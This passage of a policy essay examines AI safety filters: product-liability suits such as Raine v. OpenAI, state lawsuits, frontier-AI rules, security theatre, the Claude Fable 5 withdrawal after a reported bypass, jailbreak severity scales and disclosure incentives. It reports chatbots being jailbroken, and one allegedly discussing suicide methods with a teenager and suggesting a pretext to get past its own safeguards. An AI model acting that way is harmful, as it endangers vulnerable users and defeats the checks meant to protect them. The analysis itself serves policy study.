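where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. This assumes that the precaution removes the danger completely. For a filter that people can bypass, P has to be the amount by which the filter lowers the chance of harm.

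Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and reduces the expected harm from $50 million to $45 million. Leaving it out would be careless, even though it prevents only a tenth of the harm, because the $5 million of harm it prevents is more than it costs. The fact that people can bypass a filter is therefore a poor excuse for not having one. Having a filter also isn't a complete defence if the company skipped a second precaution that would have prevented another $10 million of harm for $3 million. Jurors rarely do such sums, but comparing a precaution's cost with the harm it would prevent is a fair guide to what the lawyers argue about.

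Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* in the chatbot case *Raine v. OpenAI* sets out California's two tests for a defective design. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Makers therefore have to plan for foreseeable misuse, as a furniture company has to expect that people will stand on its chairs. A company that praises its filters in its advertising also raises the safety that consumers expect.

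A common defense is that the user broke the rules, which can support an argument that the user caused the harm. In California, the user's share of the blame can reduce the damages even in a strict liability case. But forbidding jailbreaks in the terms of use shows that the company foresaw them. The terms also bind only the people who accept them, so they don't bind a stranger whom a jailbreaker injures.

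### Why a known weakness helps both sides

A provider that pays outsiders to attack its filters and fixes the flaws they find has good evidence that it took care, but the dated reports also show that it knew people could bypass the filters. Anthropic's statement that full robustness is "probably impossible" is likewise both a warning to users not to rely on the filters and an admission that the company sells a model whose filters it expects some people to bypass.

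A maker can be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew about. The Raine family's lawyers accuse OpenAI of not telling the public how easily users could circumvent ChatGPT's safety features. A company can meet the duty to warn fairly easily by publishing the weakness, but doing so doesn't strengthen the filter.

Monitoring users can weaken a company's legal defense, so a company that worried only about lawsuits might prefer not to do it. OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where employees had read the attacker's messages and debated calling the police. The law reduces the incentive not to monitor by often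 holding companies responsible for what they should have known, but proving that is harder than producing a company's own alert.

Improving a filter after someone gets hurt could also look like an admission. California's rules of evidence stop a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove negligence, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. The state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this protection doesn't extend to strict liability. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous and risk many more lawsuits just to keep one repair out of evidence. That reasoning seems right for a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

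### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August for wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

By the family's account, OpenAI was much better at detecting the danger than at responding to it. Its moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet the system never ended a conversation or notified his parents, and the chatbot discussed methods with him in detail. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal, because ChatGPT reliably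 refused to reproduce copyrighted books. The system also failed to detect the danger in the last photograph he sent, giving it a self-harm score of 0%.

The family blames OpenAI's changes to its rules for the model. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with an instruction to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a heading about taking extra care.

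The family's lawyers somewhat overstate this history. They describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text they quote is narrower. They also acknowledge that the 2025 rules still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so much of what they allege would have broken OpenAI's own instructions. The model also had a respectable reason to keep talking, since a person in crisis may take an abrupt refusal badly. But this doesn't explain why 377 flags led to nothing, and a jury could find the design defective regardless of the instructions.

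OpenAI's test results may be the most damaging evidence. In a document about GPT-5 published in August 2025, the company reported that GPT-4o scored 100% on single-question tests of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when the tests used several rounds of conversation. The family's lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with single questions, though the newer tests may have been harder in other ways too. Even so, a company would want to show a court a perfect score on an unrealistic test, while parents could have learned very little from it about the risk to a teenager who talked to the model for hours a day.

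On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The family's lawyers cite this statement as evidence that the company knew of the weakness, but in the same document they also dismiss it as a distraction from the rule changes. Both points could be true, since a company that knows its filter weakens in long conversations has more reason to keep a firm rule as a backup.

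### OpenAI's answer

In November 2025 OpenAI replied that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to the filing quoted by the technology news site Futurism. The company argued that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its protective measures, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, according to the trade publication Storyboard18. OpenAI also said that he had been suicidal for years, had sought advice elsewhere, including on a suicide forum, and had given the chatbot a false reason for his questions, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *Raine v. OpenAI* article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

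The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the answer "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade magazine.

Much of the legal case depends on whether Adam bypassed the safeguards on his own or ChatGPT showed him how. The family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT suggested the innocent reason he later gave for his questions, and that it did so while recognising that he might be asking for himself. If the transcripts confirm this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the bypass was unforeseeable. The law firm Tyson & Mendes notes that the family presents the death as a predictable result of design choices rather than of a user jailbreaking the AI.

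The hundred referrals also help both sides. They show that OpenAI had built a safeguard for people in crisis, and that it had a hundred signs that this user was in one. The terms of use seem a weaker defence, because a clause forbidding self-harm is unlikely to influence someone already planning it.

OpenAI's argument is probably stronger when it disputes causation. If Adam had been suicidal for years and had found similar information elsewhere, a jury would have to decide how much difference ChatGPT made. Researchers who study uplift ask the same question, but they can use a control group, which isn't possible in a case about one person. Outsiders can't yet judge the answer because, according to PC Gamer, OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal.

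After the family sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls. The family's lawyers call the controls cosmetic, noting that parents have to find and switch them on and that a *Washington Post* reporter got past them in minutes. The lawyers also write that the controls don't alert parents when a child discusses suicide. That looks overstated, because Carrier Management reports that parents can receive alerts when the system flags that a teenager may be in distress.

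No court appears to have decided the central claims yet. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers working with Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, filed four related private suits on 14 October 2026, after already bringing a dozen, many of which California's courts have combined into one coordinated proceeding.

Companies can also argue that product liability law shouldn't apply to a chatbot's words. When Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, was sued over another teenager's suicide, it argued in January 2025 that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). A federal judge let most of that case go ahead in May 2025, but one trial judge's early ruling doesn't bind other courts.

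### When nobody has to bypass anything

Grok's fake sexual images present a simpler legal problem than ChatGPT's conversations with Adam Raine, because users on X got the images with plain requests and xAI cannot say that they bypassed its filters. AI Forensics argues that the system "worked as intended" and that xAI therefore cannot claim the abuse was unforeseeable. It adds that xAI and X have the same owner, so the company that made the images also controlled the network that spread them.

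xAI's terms make users responsible for what Grok produces, while claiming broad rights over users' data. AI Forensics objects that this pushes the liability onto users and leaves the commercial benefit with the company. The clause might help xAI in a dispute with a user, but most victims were people in other people's photographs, and their claims don't depend on what the user agreed to.

These two cases suggest that the effort a bypass takes should matter in court as well as in the friction formula. If a plain request works, the provider has very little excuse, and it has only slightly more if the user must give a false reason that any teenager might think of. The provider has a much better defence if the jailbreak takes a specialist seven hours, though even that is foreseeable, since AISI has found universal jailbreaks in system after system. For strong filters, the argument would be about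 whether the company had done enough to prevent a bypass rather than whether it could have expected one. AI Forensics makes the related point that outsiders can evaluate both the decision to install a filter and how well the filter works.

European victims may soon have a clearer route to compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. AI Forensics noted in January that the directive was untested and that victims had no clear path to a remedy.

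### The states' lawsuits

State governments mainly claim that OpenAI misled consumers about safety, so they don't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. A filter that fails can make an advertisement false even if nobody can trace an injury to the failure.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive and unfair practices, negligence and gross negligence. It claims that OpenAI tested its products inadequately and promoted ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while the free version had no age check. The state wants civil penalties and an order against collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

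Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The states accuse OpenAI of presenting a façade of safety and note that users can easily circumvent some guardrails. Their evidence of the façade includes an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research and the app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over. Iowa also makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Arizona's Attorney General accuses the company of deception in the title of the announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

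OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). This is a better defense against a charge of indifference than against a charge of deception, because a company can work hard on its filters and still exaggerate how well they work.

A company can respond to a deception claim by making its product safer or by claiming less in its advertising, which is far cheaper. If the states win only on that claim, the chatbot could stay the same and carry a more honest warning, unless a court also orders changes to it.

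Florida law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including those where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, about 0.02% of the $850 billion at which the state's lawyers value OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and nine states together could win much more. But an order to verify ages might worry the company more than the fine.

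### What current rules require

Lawsuits usually come after the harm. Newer rules for the most capable models require companies to act beforehand, but most of these rules require a company to explain its safeguards and don't specify how well they must work.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a filter that works. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to test their safeguards and make them robust enough for the risk, including against jailbreaks. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to do adversarial testing and reduce serious risks. xAI had signed the safety chapter before the Grok episode. AI Forensics says this committed the company to identifying risks from fake intimate images, and that the EU's AI Office could investigate on that basis.

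California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents within 15 days. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outsiders to check its safeguards. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for how well a filter must work. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, so Adam Raine's death would not count as one.

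New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

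| Rule | Must the filter work? | Must someone test it? | Must the company describe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes, well enough for the risk | Yes | Yes, to the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | No set standard | As the company's own framework provides | Yes, publicly |
| New York RAISE Act | No set standard | As the company's own framework provides | Yes, publicly |
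| Illinois SB 315 | No set standard | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Yes, publicly |

Under the three state laws, a company risks penalties mainly when it fails to do what it has publicly promised. That discourages false claims, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A commitment to "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a commitment to resist 99% of known jailbreaks. The Illinois audits could correct this if auditors try to bypass the filters, but they will mostly add paperwork if auditors only check whether the company followed its own procedures.

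### Real protection or a good defence?

On the optimistic view, liability makes companies pay for harm that others would otherwise bear, so they invest in filters until further improvement costs more than it saves. The timing of OpenAI's parental controls, introduced within weeks of the Raine suit, gives this view some support, though bad publicity and a fear of new laws could explain it just as well.

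A sceptic would say that companies choose safety measures that are easy to show a court. A jury can understand a 100% test score, a hotline message or a banned account more easily than a success rate in long conversations. The Canadian law enforcement source suspected a similar motive behind the Tumbler Ridge ban.

Which view is right probably depends on the harm. Liability should work best in cases such as self-harm, where the victim is identifiable, the chat log survives and the same failure could happen to many other users. A company then faces repeated claims and has a reason to fix the cause. Liability should work much worse for an engineered pathogen or a large cyberattack. Investigators might never learn which model helped, particularly if the attacker used an open-weight one. If an outbreak did $1 trillion of damage, that would be more than OpenAI's estimated value, so the company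 could not pay for it all. For such harms, a company that thought only about lawsuits would spend too little on prevention and might spend heavily on documents for its legal defense.

If liability improves filters, safeguards for teenagers in distress should have improved faster since August 2025 than safeguards in areas where nobody has sued. To test this, outside testers would have to use long conversations and questions the company hadn't seen. If scores rose only on the tests that companies publish, the sceptics would have a strong case. The comparison would be imperfect because newspapers have also paid more attention to teenagers than to most other subjects.

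The lawsuits may produce better evidence than any experiment because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. These might show whether employees chose a safeguard because it reduced harm in tests or because a lawyer thought it would help the company in court. They might also show whether OpenAI rejected a more effective safeguard because it would have cut the time people spent on ChatGPT, as the Raine family alleges. A settlement could keep those documents private.

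If juries clear companies because they had a filter and a clause in the terms of use, other companies will copy both. Companies will have a reason to find out beforehand how often their filters fail in ordinary use, and what better ones would cost, if juries want to know those things.

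## What do filters signal, and can the signal be trusted?

A government official deciding whether to allow a new model, or a bank choosing which one to buy, has to judge the company mostly by what it shows in public, whereas a jury may eventually see its internal documents. Filters are among the few safety measures that outsiders can test themselves. A good filter may therefore be a useful signal, because a company that is careful with its filters is probably also careful with things outsiders can't check. Sceptics reply that a company can appear careful while spending much less than real care would require.

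### When a signal is worth believing

The economist Michael Spence worked out in 1973 when a signal carries information, using education as his example. Employers learn something from a degree only if less able workers would find it harder to get one. For AI companies, let V be what a reputation for safety is worth in contracts won and regulation avoided. A safeguard separates careful companies from careless ones if

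cost to a careful company < V < cost to a careless company

As a made-up example, suppose V is $50 million. A web page about responsible AI costs any company $100,000, so they all publish one and readers learn nothing from it. Passing a hard test run by outsiders might cost a careful company $20 million, because its filters are already good, and a careless one $80 million, because it would have to build them from scratch. Only the careful company will pay. If a careless one paid anyway, it would end up with a good filter, which is what the public wanted.

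Outsiders may learn very little from a safeguard, even an expensive one. A crude list of forbidden words, for instance, can block enough harmless requests to lose customers and still not stop anyone skilled. An expense also has to be visible to outsiders to work as a signal. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, but nobody outside the company can confirm this. Customers know that the company keeps their Fable 5 data for 30 days, but they can't see how well it uses the data to catch misuse.

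Independent tests, such as FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models, come closest to meeting Spence's condition. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the most robust safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, which a rival can't match by announcing that its model is safe. FAR.AI has also published a minimum standard, a set of attacks that any leading model should withstand because other developers already defend against them. A company that fails has neglected known defences. Passing is weaker evidence, and FAR.AI describes its best results as "not a certificate of safety".

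### Security theatre

The sceptics' charge is that such filters are "security theatre". Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, introduced the term in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear* for countermeasures that provide the feeling of security instead of the reality, according to *Security Theater* (Popik). One of his examples in *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) is the soldiers who guarded American airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001 with no bullets in their guns.

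Two examples in *Why Vaccine Cards Are So Easily Forged* (Schneier, 2022) closely resemble ways around AI filters. A terrorist who sees police searching bags at one subway station can walk to the next, much as a user whose request is refused can open another chatbot. Airline passengers can combine several small bottles of liquid after the security check, much as a user can split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent.

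Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, led by Michael Feffer, brought the phrase "security theatre" to AI testing in 2024. They found that companies' red-teaming exercises differed widely in purpose, in method and in how the companies used the results. They accepted that the tests could be useful, but argued that presenting them as a cure for every risk came close to security theatre.

Schneier objected in 2009 partly because politicians tend to waste money guarding against the details of the last attack, when the next attacker can choose different ones. He thought the money would do more good in investigation and emergency response, which the public rarely sees. An AI company could make the same mistake by assigning its best engineers to whichever jailbreak was in the news.

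Schneier had also conceded that reassurance can have value. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes hospitals that put electronic tags on newborns to prevent abductions. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or roughly 1 in 375,000 births. He thought the tags were mainly for the parents, who felt less safe than they were, and that a cheap measure that calmed them was worth having.

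This defence is hard to apply to AI filters because it depends on knowing the real risk. Hospitals had figures on abductions, but nobody has comparable figures for AI-assisted attacks. We therefore can't tell whether a reassuring filter brings people's fears closer to the real risk or further from it.

Schneier offered a better defence in a 2022 essay, where he argued that easily forged vaccine cards were still worth checking because most people complied and a few cheats did little damage. He made an exception for attacks with catastrophic effects, where security should stop every attacker even if that is inconvenient. That exception would cover an engineered pathogen but not scams or fake images.

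### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The best test so far of what filters signal came in June 2026, when a single reported bypass led to a leading model being taken off the market. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so only its filters kept the public from using the company's strongest hacking abilities. The White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI a week earlier. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear that the release would be the order's first test case (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

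After US officials learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass, the government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

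This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular advanced AI model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software faced interruptions too. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

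David Sacks, who had recently left his job as the White House's AI czar, made the case for the order in a post quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026). He wrote that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, the company had exposed Mythos to people who shouldn't have it.

Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. One senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem had led to the controls, and a source familiar with the calls said the company had brushed off the first warnings. A source close to Anthropic denied this, saying that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic's chief executive could be reached that day.

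The accounts disagree most about what the bypass exposed. According to Fox Business, officials worried that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that it found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

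Anthropic bases its case on a comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the one exploit that Fable 5 produced.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and agreed with Anthropic. She wrote, "It's not a jailbreak," and called it work that defenders need to do (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Anthropic chose to show her the findings, so she wasn't a randomly selected judge. But she knows the field well, having set up Microsoft's first programme for paying people who report flaws.

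Anthropic's account of this bypass is more convincing because Anthropic named the models it tested, so anyone who has Amazon's report can repeat the comparison. The claim about full hacking abilities came from unnamed officials who offered no public evidence. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described the bypass's severity as contested two weeks after the order.

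Another finding gave officials better reason to worry. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic didn't count this jailbreak as universal, but it suggests that a skilled team could make quick progress. Sacks's argument depends on what such a team might eventually achieve.

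The government's response also didn't match how broadly the bypass worked. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in GPT-5.5 that spring, yet the model was still publicly available in June. This may be partly because GPT-5.5 was less capable at hacking than Mythos, so a failure of its filters posed less risk.

A list of known bypasses can make a cautious company look worse than a careless one, and this may have happened to Anthropic. Fable 5's classifier deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. A user who gets one of them answered has bypassed the filter without getting anything dangerous. A more permissive company would have answered the request, so there would have been no bypass to report.

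### What the repair achieved

To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, which the engineers already knew about, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. The classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often.

If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the repair probably did not make the public much safer. By its account, the bypass allowed only routine defensive work that weaker models would do for anyone. The new classifier may also stop more dangerous variants, but Anthropic gives no figure for those. If it doesn't, either the original bypass was worse than Anthropic admits or the repair was meant mainly to satisfy the government. The second possibility is close to what Schneier meant by guarding against the last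 attack.

The same doubt applies to the order. If other available models could write the same exploit, withdrawing Fable 5 for nearly three weeks kept very little from attackers, while defenders lost a useful tool. Moussouris called it an "own goal". The order makes more sense if officials feared what someone might extract next and wanted time to find out.

Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, government experts thought highly of the filters in place when another part of the same department ordered the restriction. Anthropic benefits from this judgement and reported it without any test results. Still, it would have been taking a big risk by misquoting a government agency on the day the government lifted the controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce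 secretary, said that the two weeks' work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but he didn't say how much the risk had changed.

### Grading a bypass

Part of the trouble was that companies and officials had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores each jailbreak on four axes. It was developing the scale with partners including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose report had started the affair.

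| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many offensive tasks |
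| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is scored CJS-0, however famous or easy to use it is. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, or if a narrow jailbreak reveals one very dangerous flaw in widely used software.

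A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, the top of the scale, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A jailbreak that yields a textbook example of a common database attack gets CJS-0, the bottom.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in logging software used by a vast number of programs, to show why a jailbreak's severity depends on when it happens. If somebody had jailbroken a model to find the flaw before it became public in December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe, because it would have given the attacker a way into computers all over the world that no other tool could provide. A jailbreak that produces exactly the same answer today is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

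This is the right comparison for judging how much a bypass adds to the danger, and uplift studies make the same one. But CJS-0 doesn't mean that the ability is harmless. For example, a computer that nobody has patched since 2021 is still open to Log4Shell. The baseline could also become an excuse, since each company can point to its rivals' models to show that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing. If every company did this, a dangerous ability could spread through the industry while nearly every new jailbreak scored zero.

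By Anthropic's account, the bypass that led to Fable 5's shutdown would presumably score CJS-0. The company may well be right, but it drafted the scale afterwards and had an obvious interest in the result. The rule against lowering a score doesn't help much if the developer sets the first score.

CNAS proposes that the government grade jailbreaks, with CAISI and the National Security Agency receiving reports, reproducing the jailbreaks, and testing them on other companies' models before officials choose a response. Its four grading axes overlap with Anthropic's, but one, depth, is different. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long agentic task, which matters greatly to a hacker.

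In November the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the one security teams use for ordinary software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. An industry body is somewhat more independent than a single company assessing its own work, though its members still make the models.

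### Hide it or fix it?

Anthropic had a lot to lose in June. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it had filed to sell shares to the public. Bove points out that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models at any time could have cast doubt on the sale. Other companies will have noticed that one reported bypass could leave a company without its best product for weeks, even if the bypass gave attackers nothing new.

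Whether a company reports a flaw in its own filter depends on how likely outsiders are to find it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that reporting the flaw carries a 10% chance of a shutdown. If the company keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that somebody else finds the flaw, and then a 40% chance of a shutdown because officials feel deceived. The overall chance of a shutdown from keeping quiet is 8%, so a company that cares only about its product will hide the flaw. If outsiders had a 50% chance of finding it, that figure would rise to 20% and reporting would be the better choice. Reporting would also be better if officials had a severity scale they trusted and rarely shut down a product over a minor flaw.

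Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared the first outcome. He thought companies might now keep more models to themselves and be less willing to talk to the government about vulnerabilities, because Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired.

AI companies can already hide bypasses fairly easily. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic pay people to find jailbreaks for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Participants must sign agreements not to discuss what they find without permission, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has fixed. The companies also grade the findings themselves, and may be tempted to grade them in their models' favour because they like to advertise that their models withstood testing. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly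 xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. He and Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, are campaigning for better reporting channels, so they are not neutral, but they have first-hand experience of the current ones. Longpre and Appel (2025) had already warned in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers either don't report flaws, because they lack legal protection, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem.

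The Fable 5 affair led to some openness. Anthropic now lets anybody report a hacking jailbreak for Fable 5 without signing a secrecy agreement. It doesn't pay researchers for these reports, but they may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to let officials test its most advanced models, with their safeguards, before release. Its programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks stayed closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treated hacking differently because of outside pressure, after the government had acted over it, and not because hacking is the greater danger.

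So the same pressure can push a company either way, and we can't infer from what Anthropic did after being caught in public how another company will handle a flaw that only its own staff know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, alert every affected company and publish how long each took to fix its flaws. In the example, this would raise the chance that a hidden bypass becomes known.

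### Feeling safer than one is

Schneier also warned in 2007 that too much theatre leaves people feeling safer than they are. Good test results can have this effect even when they are accurate. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes results for 78 of them in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker puts the chance that a jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026.

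These figures are for one attempt, and a real attacker can try again, so an official would be wrong to read "1.4%" as the chance that a determined person gets through. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made 20 would succeed at least once 69% of the time against the first model and 25% of the time against the second. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that catches a request once will often catch it again, so the true figures could be much lower. They could also be higher for a skilled attacker who learns from each failure.

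Public tests of this kind are still much better than a company's own assurances, because they let a buyer compare models. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so they don't end up in models' training data, which makes a good score harder to fake.

News of a bypass can mislead people in the opposite direction. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Mythos Preview and noted that its restriction had not lasted a week. That is a fair criticism of anyone who had believed the filter was perfect. Anthropic had said at launch that it wasn't, but such a caveat is easy to overlook when the company is also announcing its strongest safeguards yet. Officials who assume a filter can't be bypassed are likely to approve a model too readily, then overreact when someone bypasses it.

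False reassurance probably does the most harm to people who could be using the time to protect themselves. Suppose a hospital puts off fixing its software because it has heard that AI companies block hackers. It will waste the few months before open-weight models catch up, and may be worse off than if it had never heard of the filters.

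## What do filters cost, and would the effort do more good elsewhere?

Filters take money and skilled staff to build, and they block people who mean no harm. The second drawback is probably larger, because harmful requests, such as those from users planning an attack, are so rare that even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless ones.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, the filter blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones. It also blocks 9,999 harmless ones, or about 105 for each harmful one it blocks.

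A developer can make the same filter looser or stricter, which trades one kind of mistake for the other. These numbers are made up too:

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, out of 999,900 | Harmless blocks per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.05%) | 80 | 500 | 6 |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1%) | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
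| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5%) | 99 | 49,995 | 505 |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches four more harmful requests and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each harmful one. If a false positive wastes $1 of somebody's time, the change is worth making only if each extra harmful request would have done more than $10,000 of damage on average. A request for help with a pathogen might well exceed that, since a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $1 million. A request for a scam message almost certainly wouldn't. If half the people who are blocked get the same answer through a bypass, the average damage has to exceed $20,000.

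### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately chose a strict setting for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic sorts requests related to hacking into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders
- high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing, which is legitimate if the system's owner has agreed to it
- low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other models can already find
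- benign work, such as debugging, installing fixes and analysing logs.

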